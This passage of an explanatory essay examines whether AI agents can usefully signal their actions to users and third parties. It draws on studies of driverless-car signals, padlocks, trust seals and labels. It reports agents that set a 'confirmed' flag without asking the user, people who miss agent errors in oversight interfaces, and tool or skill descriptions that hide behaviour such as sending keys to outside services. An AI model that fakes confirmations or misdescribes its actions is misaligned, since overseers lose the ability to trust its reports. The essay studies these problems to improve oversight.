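| Protect himself | To know which details went out, and to whom | Yes |
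| Complain | A record of what happened, and someone who has to answer | Yes |

Without a way to object, Ben can only try to stop the email by ringing Ana and hoping she answers before the agent sends it, which may happen within a second. He could still ask his bank to watch the account, or complain to Ana afterwards. Those options are useful, but a plain message after the event would let him do the same things.

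Notifying Ben also has drawbacks. The software has to identify the account as his and find his number. The notice would also reveal something about Ana's dealings with her landlord, which she may prefer to keep private. And if her agent sends 20 messages a day that each mention two other people, that makes 40 notices a day. Her friends would soon stop paying attention to them, as she has with her own approval prompts.

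Self-driving cars provide much of the best evidence on whether a machine can usefully signal its next move to outsiders. Like Ben, a pedestrian has no contract with the maker and no control over the software.

### What a car can tell a pedestrian

At a crossing without traffic lights, a driver can nod or wave to tell someone it is safe to cross. A driverless car can't, so designers have proposed external vehicle signals, which are lights, symbols or text on the outside of the car that show what it will do. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications on these signals from 2014 to 2025.

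Researchers broadly agree that a self-driving car should state what it is doing ("braking") rather than tell people what to do ("walk"), because an instruction may reach several pedestrians at once and be right for only one of them. They still disagree about whether cars need such signals at all, because people mostly judge a car by how it moves.

There is good evidence that signals can help. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) put 40 people in virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. Some of the self-driving cars they met had a band of cyan light that pulsed slowly when the car was going to give way. With the light, people in all three roles felt safer, trusted the cars more and found the situation less mentally demanding. The benefit across roles is encouraging for anyone who wants a common set of signs. But the researchers tested only encounters in which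 the car did give way, so the light was never wrong.

*External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) cites studies in which signals helped most when a car was moving slowly or when it was hard to tell what the car would do next. It proposes showing signals selectively.

Results outside virtual reality are more mixed. *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022) describes a 2017 field study by Clamann and colleagues in which a display did not affect people's willingness to cross, although participants said it was useful. In a later study with a real vehicle, Dey and colleagues found that people relied mainly on the car's movement when it conflicted with the signal.

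Companies have been cautious too. According to Tran and colleagues, the robotaxi operators Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai rely mainly on the car's movement as a signal. A dome on the roof of Waymo's cars can show when a pedestrian is crossing in front or warn cyclists that a door is about to open. The few national rules made specifically for self-driving cars mostly concern a light that shows the car is driving itself. As with the EU's Article 50, lawmakers have so far focused on identifying the machine rather than signaling what it will do next.

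### When the light is wrong

A pedestrian who learns to rely on a signal is in danger if it fails. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested this in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*. In a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds, 60 people aged 18 to 35 could walk across a projected street. Each met 50 self-driving cars, which came round a corner one at a time at 30 mph.

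The consent form explained that a pulsing white light meant the car was yielding, and that a car without the light might or might not stop. Before the first failure, each participant saw the light come on 18 times in the main experiment, and the car yielded every time. In the 37th encounter, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at full speed, which would bring it to the participant in just under three seconds.

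Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 (36%) were on the road when the car passed, although the paper's abstract gives 35%. With so few people, the true rate could be between about 24% and 49%.

The light accounts for nearly all of this. The same people had already each met 12 cars that drove past at the same speed without a light, and somebody was on the road in only four of those 636 encounters.

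The researchers excluded seven of the original 60 participants because they had been on the road in front of, or had already crossed ahead of, more than six of the 18 cars that didn't stop. They considered this behaviour unrealistic, and report that the results are generally the same with everyone included. "Unrealistic" may be too strong for at least one of the seven. Kaleefathullah's (2020) thesis on the same experiment, *External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!*, describes an excluded participant who said he always expects self-driving cars to stop for him in real life.

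After 12 more encounters in which the light was accurate, it failed a second time. This time only five of the 53 people were on the road, and Kaleefathullah reports that all five had made the same mistake the first time. All five were among the 25 people who normally saw the light a second after the car began to brake, rather than the 28 who normally saw it a second before.

The researchers had expected the opposite, because an early light encourages people to step out before they can see the car slow down. They suspect that after the first failure, people with the early light learned to wait and check that the car was braking, while the others had too little time to check. This is a guess based on five people, but it suggests that early notice is most useful to people who can check it.

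The participants' accounts differed from their behaviour. When Kaleefathullah asked what information they had used to decide whether it was safe to cross, 42 of 54 gave the car's speed the highest importance rating and only 25 gave it to the light. Yet about a third of them had walked out in front of a car that wasn't slowing down. An affected person who says they will treat a signal as one clue among several may not do so in the moment.

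An earlier experiment had a more reassuring result. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, had 18 people meet a virtual car 12 times. The front of the car showed a green walking figure when it was going to stop and a yellow hand when it wasn't. For nine of them, the display was wrong once, in the ninth encounter. None of the nine crossed, even when the car showed the yellow hand and then stopped.

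Only four or five participants saw the dangerous combination, a green figure on a car that kept going. Even if 36% of people would step out in that situation, there is an 11% to 17% chance that nobody in such a small group would. So the two experiments don't really conflict.

Afterwards, only two of the nine said the car had behaved unexpectedly, and none told the experimenter that anything had gone wrong. Their trust recovered in the next encounter. People who saw the car's behavior contradict its display didn't report it, so a company can't count on people like Ben to report an agent's mistakes, most of which they will never see.

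A false signal can also change how people feel about a danger they can see. In an online experiment with 149 people, Lau and colleagues showed a vehicle that did not yield, even though its light indicated that it would. People still felt safer than when the same vehicle had no light.

### When the car is stopping for somebody else

A signal can mislead people even when nothing is broken. A car may brake for a red light further down the road, and a pedestrian may think it is stopping for them. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, recreated this situation in virtual reality with 30 people and analysed the data from 29 of them.

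Each person had 90 chances to cross between two approaching cars. The second car stopped for the pedestrian in 80% of these and slowed to join a queue at a traffic light in the rest. It began to brake at the same moment either way. The second car gave no signal in one set of 30 trials, showed a slowly pulsing band of light in another, and flashed its headlights in a third. The researchers didn't explain what the signals meant, but British drivers commonly flash their headlights to let someone go first.

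The 522 trials in which the car was slowing for the queue ended in 14 collisions:

| Signal | Collisions in 174 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Pulsing band of light | 1 |
| Flashing headlights | 11 |

Only five people were involved in these collisions, too few to tell us much about how common the mistake would be, but the pattern is still informative. The light band, which was new to people, hardly changed when they crossed. The familiar headlights led more people to step onto the road while it was still unclear what the car would do, whether or not it was stopping for them. Familiarity made the signal both more useful and more dangerous, and a standard symbol for agents would become familiar too.

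Participants became more cautious as they went on, and nine of the 11 headlight collisions happened in the first two misleading trials of a set. But Ben might encounter a signal only once, so he might have no chance to learn from a mistake.

It is harder to tell whom a signal is for when there are several cars on the road. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, had 45 people cross a virtual street with several lanes. The misleading signals came mainly from cars yielding in a different lane. Text telling people to "Walk" caused more misjudgements than text describing the car as "Braking", which supports the principle of stating what the machine is doing. But the descriptions took more attention and distracted people more. Most participants were young transport researchers or practitioners, so other pedestrians might find the descriptions even harder to use.

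Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a car's signal may be meant for someone else. Designers have done little work on the alternative of addressing the signal to one person. Tran and colleagues count only 13 studies of such signals, along with 14 on failures, misleading signals and similar problems.

Agents have an advantage here because they can send a message to Ben's phone that nobody else sees. It is harder for them to know that Ben is the person to tell. A car's cameras can detect a pedestrian at the kerb, but Ana's agent sees only a row of digits on the second sheet of a file. The label "for Ana", though true, could mislead Ben in the same way as the headlights. If he took it to mean that the email concerned only Ana, he would have no reason to ask what was in it.

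### What the pedestrian has and Ben doesn't

In the first failure at Leeds, almost two thirds of the participants were not on the road when the car passed. Most of these people seem to have relied more on the car's movement than on its light. Some had started to cross but stepped back when they saw that the car wasn't slowing. Ben has no such movement to watch, because an agent doesn't visibly slow down before it sends an email. If a notice on his phone were wrong, nothing around him would show it.

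In one respect, this makes a signal more useful to Ben than to a pedestrian. A light on a car adds a little to what people can already see, which is why researchers still argue about whether it is necessary. The notice would be Ben's only information. But he would have to take it on trust, and the Leeds results show that people readily trust a signal even when they can check it against the car in front of them.

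Doing nothing is also riskier for Ben than for a pedestrian. A pedestrian who misses or doesn't understand the light can stay on the kerb and lose a few seconds, but if Ben misses a notice, the agent sends his bank details anyway. A signal that outsiders often overlook may be acceptable on a car, where hesitation is usually safe, but it gives very little protection to someone who has to act to avoid the harm.

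Finally, the pedestrian and the car meet in the same place at the same time. The car has to get past the pedestrian, so the pedestrian's decision affects what happens next. Ana's agent, by contrast, doesn't need anything from Ben and can finish its task while he is asleep.

### Recording lights

Recording lights are a more everyday example of a signal to outsiders. Many laptops have a small light next to the webcam, and Meta's camera glasses have one on the frame that turns on while they record. The light shows only that the camera is on.

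People could easily miss even an indicator light. A laptop user at least sits right in front of the webcam light, but a stranger across a café is much less likely to notice a light on someone's glasses, especially in sunshine.

People can miss even a large light. In pilot tests by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, some participants overlooked the light band on an approaching car, so the researchers had to make it brighter before they could study whether people trusted it too much.

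Someone who notices the light still has to interpret it. It could mean the glasses are taking a photo, recording video, streaming live or just switched on. It doesn't show whether software is identifying faces or who will see the result.

But a recording light can give Ben more control than most notices about agents would. If he sees it in time, he can turn away, stop talking, leave the room or ask the wearer to stop. He doesn't need an account or a complaints form to do any of this, because the camera can record him only while he is there.

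But the light goes off when the recording ends, and the data remains. If the wearer's agent searches the video a month later and sends a clip to someone, Ben sees no light. His bank details raise the same problem, because Ana got them from him properly, long before her agent opened the spreadsheet.

### Calls, meetings and emails

A disclosure is useful mainly if it comes before the person has shared any information. Phone calls are the easiest case. Suppose Ana's agent rings a plumber and begins, "I'm an AI assistant calling for Ana about a broken boiler, and I'm recording this call." The plumber can hang up, ask for Ana or decide what to mention, because he hasn't told the agent anything yet. If the agent said this at the end of the call, he couldn't take back what he had already told it.

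Saying "I'm an AI" would identify the caller, but the plumber also needs to know who the call is for, what it is about and whether the agent is keeping a recording. The agent can say all of this in one sentence that takes a few seconds. That sentence doesn't help Ben if the agent then tells the plumber that Ben will be at home and gives out Ben's mobile number.

Meetings are harder because people arrive at different times and have different amounts of power. An AI note-taker may appear in the list of participants, or the host may announce it at the start. Someone who joins late misses the announcement. A junior employee who hears it may not want to object in front of a manager, and may not realistically be able to leave. A line in the invitation the day before would be more useful, because people could object privately or decide what not to bring up. Some note-takers record the sound on one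 participant's computer and never appear in the meeting, so the others have to rely on that person to tell them.

People who are discussed in a meeting but don't attend get no signal from any of these methods. If Ana's colleagues talk about why someone is on sick leave, that person may never learn that a recording exists.

The recipient of an agent's email usually finds out about it when it arrives. A line such as "Ana's AI assistant wrote and sent this" still lets the landlord check an odd request with Ana before acting on it. The line comes too late to help Ben, who doesn't receive the email, because the landlord gets the spreadsheet at the same time.

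Ben could prevent this only if the agent told him first and waited. If it waited an hour and sent the email unless he objected, he would be protected only when he was awake and looking at his phone. If it waited for his permission instead, anyone mentioned in one of Ana's emails could hold up the email indefinitely by not replying. Neither rule would work for dozens of emails a day, though either might be reasonable for the rare message that could do someone serious harm.

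A better time to tell Ben would have been when he sent Ana his account number. If their chat had shown "Ana's assistant can read this conversation", he could have given her the number in person or asked her to delete it after she paid him. The software would not have needed to identify him in a spreadsheet months later, or to reach him in the second before an email went out. But the notice would tell him only that the agent had access, not what it was going to do. And if most of his friends had agents, he would see it in nearly every chat and probably stop reading it.

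## Can a standard label make people feel safer than they are?

A label that is accurate by its own rules can still cause false reassurance, which means that it makes people feel safer than the facts behind it justify. This problem differs from the one with the simulated car at Leeds, whose light endangered pedestrians when it was wrong.

Suppose the maker of Ana's agent has it mark payments, deletions and messages to strangers "caution" and everything else "routine". The agent prepares an email to Ana's landlord with Ben's bank details attached. Ana has written to her landlord for years, so the agent correctly marks the email "routine". She could easily conclude that something had checked the attachment, although the label depends only on the type of action and who receives the message.

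### People read more into a label than it means

For many years, browsers showed a padlock when a site used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection so that nobody between the browser and the site can read or alter the data. The padlock did not show who ran the site. Criminals could set up HTTPS as easily as anyone else, so the padlock also appeared on fake bank sites that stole passwords.

von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 American users of Chrome, the browser made by their employer, Google. Given a list of possible meanings for the padlock, only 11% chose the secure connection and nothing else. Another 59% chose it along with other promises, such as that the website itself was secure. The remaining 30% missed the correct meaning and expected some other protection.

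The researchers also showed people a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. When the address bar had a padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% when there was no icon. Some of that gap is sensible, because it is risky to enter a card number on a site without a secure connection. But among people who mentioned the padlock, those who misunderstood it were more likely to call the shop trustworthy than those who understood it (88% against 75%).

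Participants weren't spending real money, and a survey question about trust may make people look harder for a padlock than usual. Still, von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser showed signs of HTTPS.

Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) explains why Google was dropping the padlock from Chrome. Google had redesigned the icon in 2016 because people misunderstood it, but the redesign had little success. By 2023, over 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used HTTPS, and so did nearly all phishing sites. The FBI had warned the public in 2019 not to trust a site just because it had a lock icon, as iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* reports. Chrome replaced the lock with a neutral "tune" icon, of the kind that usually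 leads to settings, and continued to warn people about unencrypted connections.

Agent makers could mark only the exceptions, as browsers do. But a browser can determine for certain whether a connection is encrypted, while an agent's software can only estimate whether an action is harmful.

People could easily read too much into the labels agents already have. A web search tool is "read-only" under MCP's definition, even if the agent types Ben's account number into the search box.

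### Risky parties may want the label most

Website owners could once pay for a "trust seal", a badge to display where customers register or check out. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with seals deserved more trust. The data came from SiteAdvisor, where Edelman sat on the advisory board. The company's software entered a new email address in each site's forms and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

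| Popular websites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal, the best known | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

A seal is evidence of good behaviour only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman found TRUSTe's seal on about 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so seeing it should have made a customer slightly more suspicious. The pattern held when he allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads.

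Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Dishonest sites have the most to gain from a seal that is easy to get and that customers trust. TRUSTe relied largely on what sites reported about themselves and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. The companies it certified also paid it.

Part of the gap may have arisen because TRUSTe's rules differed from SiteAdvisor's tests. TRUSTe checked for a privacy policy but didn't limit how much email a site could send. One certified site, Maxmoolah, had a policy that let it share addresses with other companies, and an address entered there received 485 emails a week. The seal could therefore be accurate under TRUSTe's rules but of little help to someone who wanted to avoid junk mail.

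TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion when an early version was circulating. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Applying therefore took some work, but that doesn't show that the sites that passed were safer than the rest.

BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and its members did better, but it had so few members that their difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. The checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new applicants for its privacy seal.

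Agent developers also have an incentive to avoid "caution" labels, because an agent that triggers fewer of them seems smoother to use. They can do this without lying. For example, if "caution" applies only to purchases above a limit, an agent can split a large purchase into smaller ones that are each labeled "routine".

### Actions without a warning look safe

When some items carry a warning, people may assume that the others have passed a check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested this with news headlines. In the first study, 5,271 people rated 24 headlines, 12 of them false. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed them.

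The notices slightly lowered how accurate people thought the disputed headlines were. On a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate), people rated those headlines 0.187 on average, while a group that saw no notices rated false headlines 0.220. But people who saw notices on some false headlines rated the false headlines without one 0.229 on average, a statistically significant but tiny rise of about 0.01.

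The second study used a more obvious mark, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. In it, 1,568 people who share political content online said whether they would consider sharing each headline. Of the 16 false headlines each person saw, 12 had the stamp.

| Headline | Would share, no stamps anywhere | Would share, stamps on most false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False, with stamp | – | 16.1% |
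| False, without stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, without stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% |

Overall, the stamps made people less willing to share false news. Across all 16 false headlines, stamped or not, people were willing to share about 21%, down from 29.8%. If the two effects stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of the false headlines would have increased the sharing of false news overall. But the side effect would probably shrink as stamps became rarer, because a missing stamp would then mean less.

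Some of this reasoning is rational. Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that anyone who thinks fact-checkers are usually right should believe an unmarked headline a little more, since it might have been checked and passed. But it might also never have been checked. The effect appeared even though the researchers had told people that unchecked headlines would have no stamp.

The effect disappeared when the researchers also stamped most of the true headlines "TRUE". People in that group were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps.

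A similar effect appears with labels about AI. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed 1,354 people 24 social media posts, some with "AI-Generated" on the picture. The label described only the picture's origin, so a post with an AI picture could still make a true claim. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI pictures. They also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI pictures. The effect may not be universal, as the paper also describes a study by Li and Yang in which labels on text did not significantly change perceived accuracy.

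Miotto and Helberger raised the same concern about the EU's draft labelling code, warning that people could take a missing label to mean a human made the content. They suggested a fuller label describing how the maker used AI and what safeguards applied.

For agents, the equivalent of the "TRUE" stamp would be a third label. Ana would see "caution", "checked, no private data found" or "not checked", so she wouldn't have to guess what a blank meant. This would probably reduce the implied truth effect but bring back the padlock's problem, because she might think "checked" meant the whole email was fine.

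### The label takes the place of checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests without looking for evidence against it. Mitchell and colleagues connect it to the "irony of automation", the idea that people find it harder to step in reliably as a system becomes more capable. A label that is usually right gives people a reason to stop looking for signs that it is wrong.

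Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested something close to such a label in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). They gave 12 employees of a large technology company finished answers from Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, and asked whether each was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Each person judged four answers using the agent's ordinary log of its steps and four using a new interface. The interface kept the log and added the agent's assumptions, along with a list of the task's requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross.

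The counts below follow from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new interface but didn't find more of them. Their accuracy rose slightly, but only because they accepted more correct answers. When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident in their judgment than they were without the new interface.

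Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks made people too confident. The interface based the ticks on the agent's own log, so a requirement got a tick even if the log wrongly recorded that the agent had met it. One participant complained that the tick made the interface seem completely confident.

The study had only 12 participants, so the size of the rise in confidence is very uncertain, and the interface changed too many things at once to attribute the rise to the ticks alone. The study also doesn't show that people checked less. All of them used the log at some point, and many repeated the agent's task in their own browser, which few would do for an everyday errand.

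An earlier study in the same paper suggests how a tidy summary can mislead. Twelve people, most of whom had used the agent before, judged answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks differed. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

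Even active checking can produce false confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding faults varied widely. A designer will therefore learn little about Ana's actual control by asking whether she feels in control.

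### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

These four problems don't settle whether people would be better off without the label. An invented example helps show what the answer depends on. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. It labels 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones "caution", and everything else "routine".

| Label | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
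| Caution | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
| Routine | 1 | about 9,490 | about 9,491 |

Only 9 of the 509 cautions, or about 1 in 57, are about a real harm. The labels are still informative, because without them Ana would know only that 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful. Among actions labeled "routine", about 1 in 9,500 is harmful, so she can reasonably relax about them but should still give them some thought.

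Suppose she does stop. She reads only the cautions and prevents 80% of the harmful actions among them, or 7.2 of the 10. If she would have prevented 50% by reading everything without labels, the labels help her prevent about two more. At 16 seconds per action, they also cut her reading time from 44 hours to a little over two.

Now suppose the labels mark only half of the harmful actions. Ana stops 80% of those five, or four, and would have done better without labels. The break-even point comes from dividing the share she would stop unaided by the share of marked harms she stops:

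> 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.625

If people reading without labels stop half of harmful actions, labels have to mark more than 62.5% of those actions to do better. If people stop only 13.6% without labels, as they did with the planted command in Anthropic's test, the threshold falls to 17%.

Other experiments give different starting points. The figures reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* imply that people who approved actions one by one blocked about 60% of those that went beyond the user's request. Hossain and colleagues' short descriptions and consequence statements give two more starting points.

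| What people saw without caution labels | Harmful or unauthorised actions stopped | Share that labels must mark to do better |
|---|---|---|
| One planted command in a coding session | 13.6% | 17% |
| Short descriptions | 45% | 56% |
| One-by-one approval of everyday actions | about 60% | 75% |
| Consequence statements | 76% | 95% |

The danger of a label therefore depends on how well people did without it. Even a mediocre label could help someone who clicks through everything, because they barely check requests anyway. A bookkeeper who opens every attachment to check it could become less safe with a label that is right most of the time. Ordinary users are probably nearer the top of the table, because bad requests are much rarer in real use than in the other experiments.

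The 80% is the most doubtful number in the example. With 56 false alarms for every real one, people could soon treat cautions as they treat other prompts. If Ana stopped only 13.6% of the harmful actions marked "caution", the labels would protect her from about 12% of all the harm, slightly less than if she read everything without labels. So the label has to make people read more carefully, as well as show them where to look.

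An average can also hide who is harmed. An agent could reach 90% by marking every fraudulent payment and missing every email that exposes someone like Ben. Those labels would make Ana much safer, but Ben would lose whatever protection he got when she read without them.

### Labels that do help

Good evidence shows that standard labels can help people who use them. In a 2010 experiment by Kelley and colleagues, 764 people looked up facts in companies' privacy policies. They found information more accurately and quickly in standard formats, including a table modelled on the nutrition label on food packets, than in ordinary policies. However, the participants were asked to look, and an agent's maker can't count on users to look at its labels.

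The "FALSE" stamps are also evidence that labels can work, since they cut people's willingness to share the marked headlines by almost half. Unlike a padlock or a trust seal, each stamp identified a specific fault in a specific item.

Evidence that people trust a label is much less useful. Miotto and Helberger mention a study in which certification labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. TRUSTe advertised its seal with a customer's report that registrations had increased, but more registrations don't benefit the public if the seal attracts untrustworthy sites.

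Food labels can also work by changing the product. Shangguan and colleagues combined the results of 60 food-labelling studies in 2019 and found that labelling was associated with a cut of about 64% in the artificial trans fats that makers put in their products, and about 9% in sodium. Trans fats were also attracting bans and bad publicity at the time, so labels may not account for the whole cut in them. But shoppers who never read labels still benefit when a maker changes a recipe to avoid printing a number that looks bad.

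An agent's maker might respond in the same way to a compulsory label such as "contains another person's bank details". If that label kept interrupting users and making the agent look careless, the maker would have a reason to build an agent that leaves out the second sheet unless Ana asks for it. Ben would then be safer even if Ana never read a label.

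## Does the signal match what the agent then does?

A label such as "contains another person's bank details" protects Ben only if it is true, and that depends partly on who writes it. The writer could be the agent, the maker of the email tool, the application that runs the agent, or a separate program that records the agent's calls (the exact instructions it sends to tools, including details such as the address and the attachment). All four could describe Ana's email accurately and still tell her quite different things.

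| Author | How it might describe Ana's email |
|---|---|
| The agent | "Sending your landlord the heating costs, as you asked" |
| The tool's maker | "Sends an email. Not read-only, not destructive, can reach outsiders" |
| The application | "Send email · to the landlord's address · attachment: bills.xlsx, 2 sheets" |
| A separate recorder | "14:02:07 · email tool called · 1 recipient · 1 attachment, 48 KB" |

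The agent has the most information about the task, including Ana's request, its own plan and whatever it has read so far. But a language model can write a description that doesn't match its call, and the agent may never have opened the second sheet. Its developer wants it to finish tasks, and training on users' approvals could reward descriptions that are easy to skim.

An agent's own word may be unreliable, as a small test shows. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, asked agents to delete a note with a tool that required a "confirmed" setting in the call. In five of the six programs they tried, the model filled in the setting without asking the user. This caused no harm because the user did want the note deleted, but the "confirmation" didn't reflect anything a person had done.

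The tool's maker should know the code, but writes the description before Ana has an email to send. The description may be out of date, or the maker may have filled in the hints from a template. For this reason, Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the presence of a hint is weak evidence that its maker chose it. Makers also want agents to pick their tools, which gives them a reason to make the tools sound capable and safe.

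The application receives the exact call before the tool does and can open the attachment, so it is in the best position to warn Ana about the second sheet. But it can't monitor what the tool does after receiving the call, and its maker wants a product that feels quick to use.

A separate recorder can expose a false description because neither the agent nor the toolmaker writes the record. It misses whatever happens outside the connection it watches, and it may be unable to read encrypted content. To help Ana in time, it would have to hold the call until she answered. What it looks for depends on who runs it. A recorder that belongs to Ana's employer, for example, might check closely for company data and ignore Ben's.

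### When descriptions and code disagree

Agents choose tools by reading descriptions written by the tools' makers, and an application could show users the same text. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, checked whether these descriptions match the code. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, and 2,170 of the tools had no description.

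For the rest, their software gathered the code behind each tool and asked a language model both whether the description and code agreed and whether they conflicted. Asking only one question would have biased the results, because the model tended to find whatever it was asked to look for. When the two answers contradicted each other, the software used a third prompt to decide between them.

The software found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those with a description. About 35% of the servers had at least one. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged tools by hand and found that eight had no mismatch. They also checked 200 tools that the software had passed and found mismatches in five. If those error rates hold for the whole collection, the true share of tools with a mismatch is closer to 13%.

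The most common fault was a description that didn't match the code. One trading tool was described as asking for the user's explicit approval before submitting an order, but its code submitted the order without asking. Another was described as converting a "local PDF file", but it uploaded the file to an outside service. An approval prompt that repeated either description would mislead the user even if the application worked perfectly.

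Agents can also load skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of task. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,556 skills that included code, and two of the researchers reviewed every one. They confirmed that 428 skills (9.4%) did something relevant to security that the description didn't cover. Another 1,106 had descriptions that covered what the code did, but in less detail. For example, a description might mention writing a report but not where the skill saves it.

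About half of the mismatches that the team's software also detected (212 of 413) involved reading a password or access key and sending it to an outside service. Some of these cases may be harmless, because online services normally require a key with each request. He and colleagues didn't try to judge the skill authors' intent. Either way, a user who read only the description wouldn't know that the skill used the key.

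A true description can also contain too little information. In *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, Wen (2026) searched 878 cybersecurity skills for four things: what the skill needs, what it produces, its limits, and an example. Only about half mentioned any limits, and 2.3% had all four. These figures are approximate because the search relied on typical words and headings.

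### Hints that change nothing

An accurate hint protects Ana only if her application uses it. Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source products that can run MCP tools. Of these, 25 were applications and 16 were developer kits for building agents. They had an AI agent trace what each product's code does by default when a model calls a tool. A second agent, from a different company, traced 20 of the products and reached the same result every time.

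| Default before an ordinary tool call | Products |
|---|---|
| The user gets a prompt | 7 |
| The tool's hints determine whether the user gets a prompt | 1 |
| A language model decides | 1 |
| No approval step | 32 |

Marking a tool as destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41 products. Some asked users for approval whether or not the tool was marked, and the others had no approval step and ignored the marking. None of the 16 developer kits had an approval step by default. Twelve let programmers add one, so products built with the kits may be safer. But 16 of the 25 finished applications had no approval step either.

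The researchers then paired each application with 269 tools that can, for example, delete data, send messages or move money. In 60.7% of the pairings, the tool would run without anyone's approval. That share depends heavily on which applications the researchers count, and it drops to 47.5% when they include seven closed-source products, whose behaviour they took from the documentation.

Part of the problem is that toolmakers and application makers rely on each other. The maker of one mapping-software server left its confirmation step off by default, reasoning that applications already check destructive calls.

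If every application followed MCP's cautious defaults and asked the user for approval unless the maker had marked the tool read-only or non-destructive, the share of pairings without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. In all the remaining cases, the tool's hints mark it as safe. The estimate leaves out dangerous tools that the researchers' software failed to flag. Including them raises the share to at least 10.6% across all 41 products.

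Some of those hints may be correct. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, although it isn't destructive under MCP's definition, so Ana's email tool could have accurate hints and still be among the 5.4%.

Relying on hints would also produce many more unnecessary prompts, and users would probably become habituated to them faster. For tools that the software flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairings in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

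The study counts every pairing of tool and application equally, even if few people use the two together. It also counts a prompt as approval whether or not anyone reads it, so the 5.4% measures how often an application would fail to ask for approval, not how often harm would result.

### Six years of app privacy labels

App stores have the longest record of labels that software makers fill in themselves. Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. Developers state what data their app collects and why, and people can read the label before installing the app.

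Problems with Apple's privacy labels appeared almost immediately. MacRumors' *More Than a Dozen Apps With 'Misleading or Flat-Out Inaccurate' Privacy Labels* (2021) describes a spot check by Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post. One game had the label "No Data Collected" but sent the phone's advertising identifier to companies including Facebook and Google. Apple stated in fine print that it had not verified the information.

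Researchers have since run much larger audits. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) ran iPhone apps and compared the data that left the phone with the apps' labels. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels of popular Android games with the developers' privacy policies. *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) independently recorded what apps on Apple's Vision Pro headset sent during 20 minutes of automated use.

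| Audit | Apps | With a mismatch | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 | 67% | The sample favoured apps that used sensitive data or had conflicting labels and policies |
| Silva and colleagues | 7,770 | About 53% | The developer wrote both documents, and either could be wrong |
| Xiong and colleagues | 324 | 58% | The figure also includes errors in privacy policies and machine-readable declarations |

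In the Vision Pro audit, 64 apps (20%) sent data that their developers had explicitly said they didn't collect. Silva and colleagues also cite a test of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which Arkalakis and colleagues found that 81% misrepresented their data practices.

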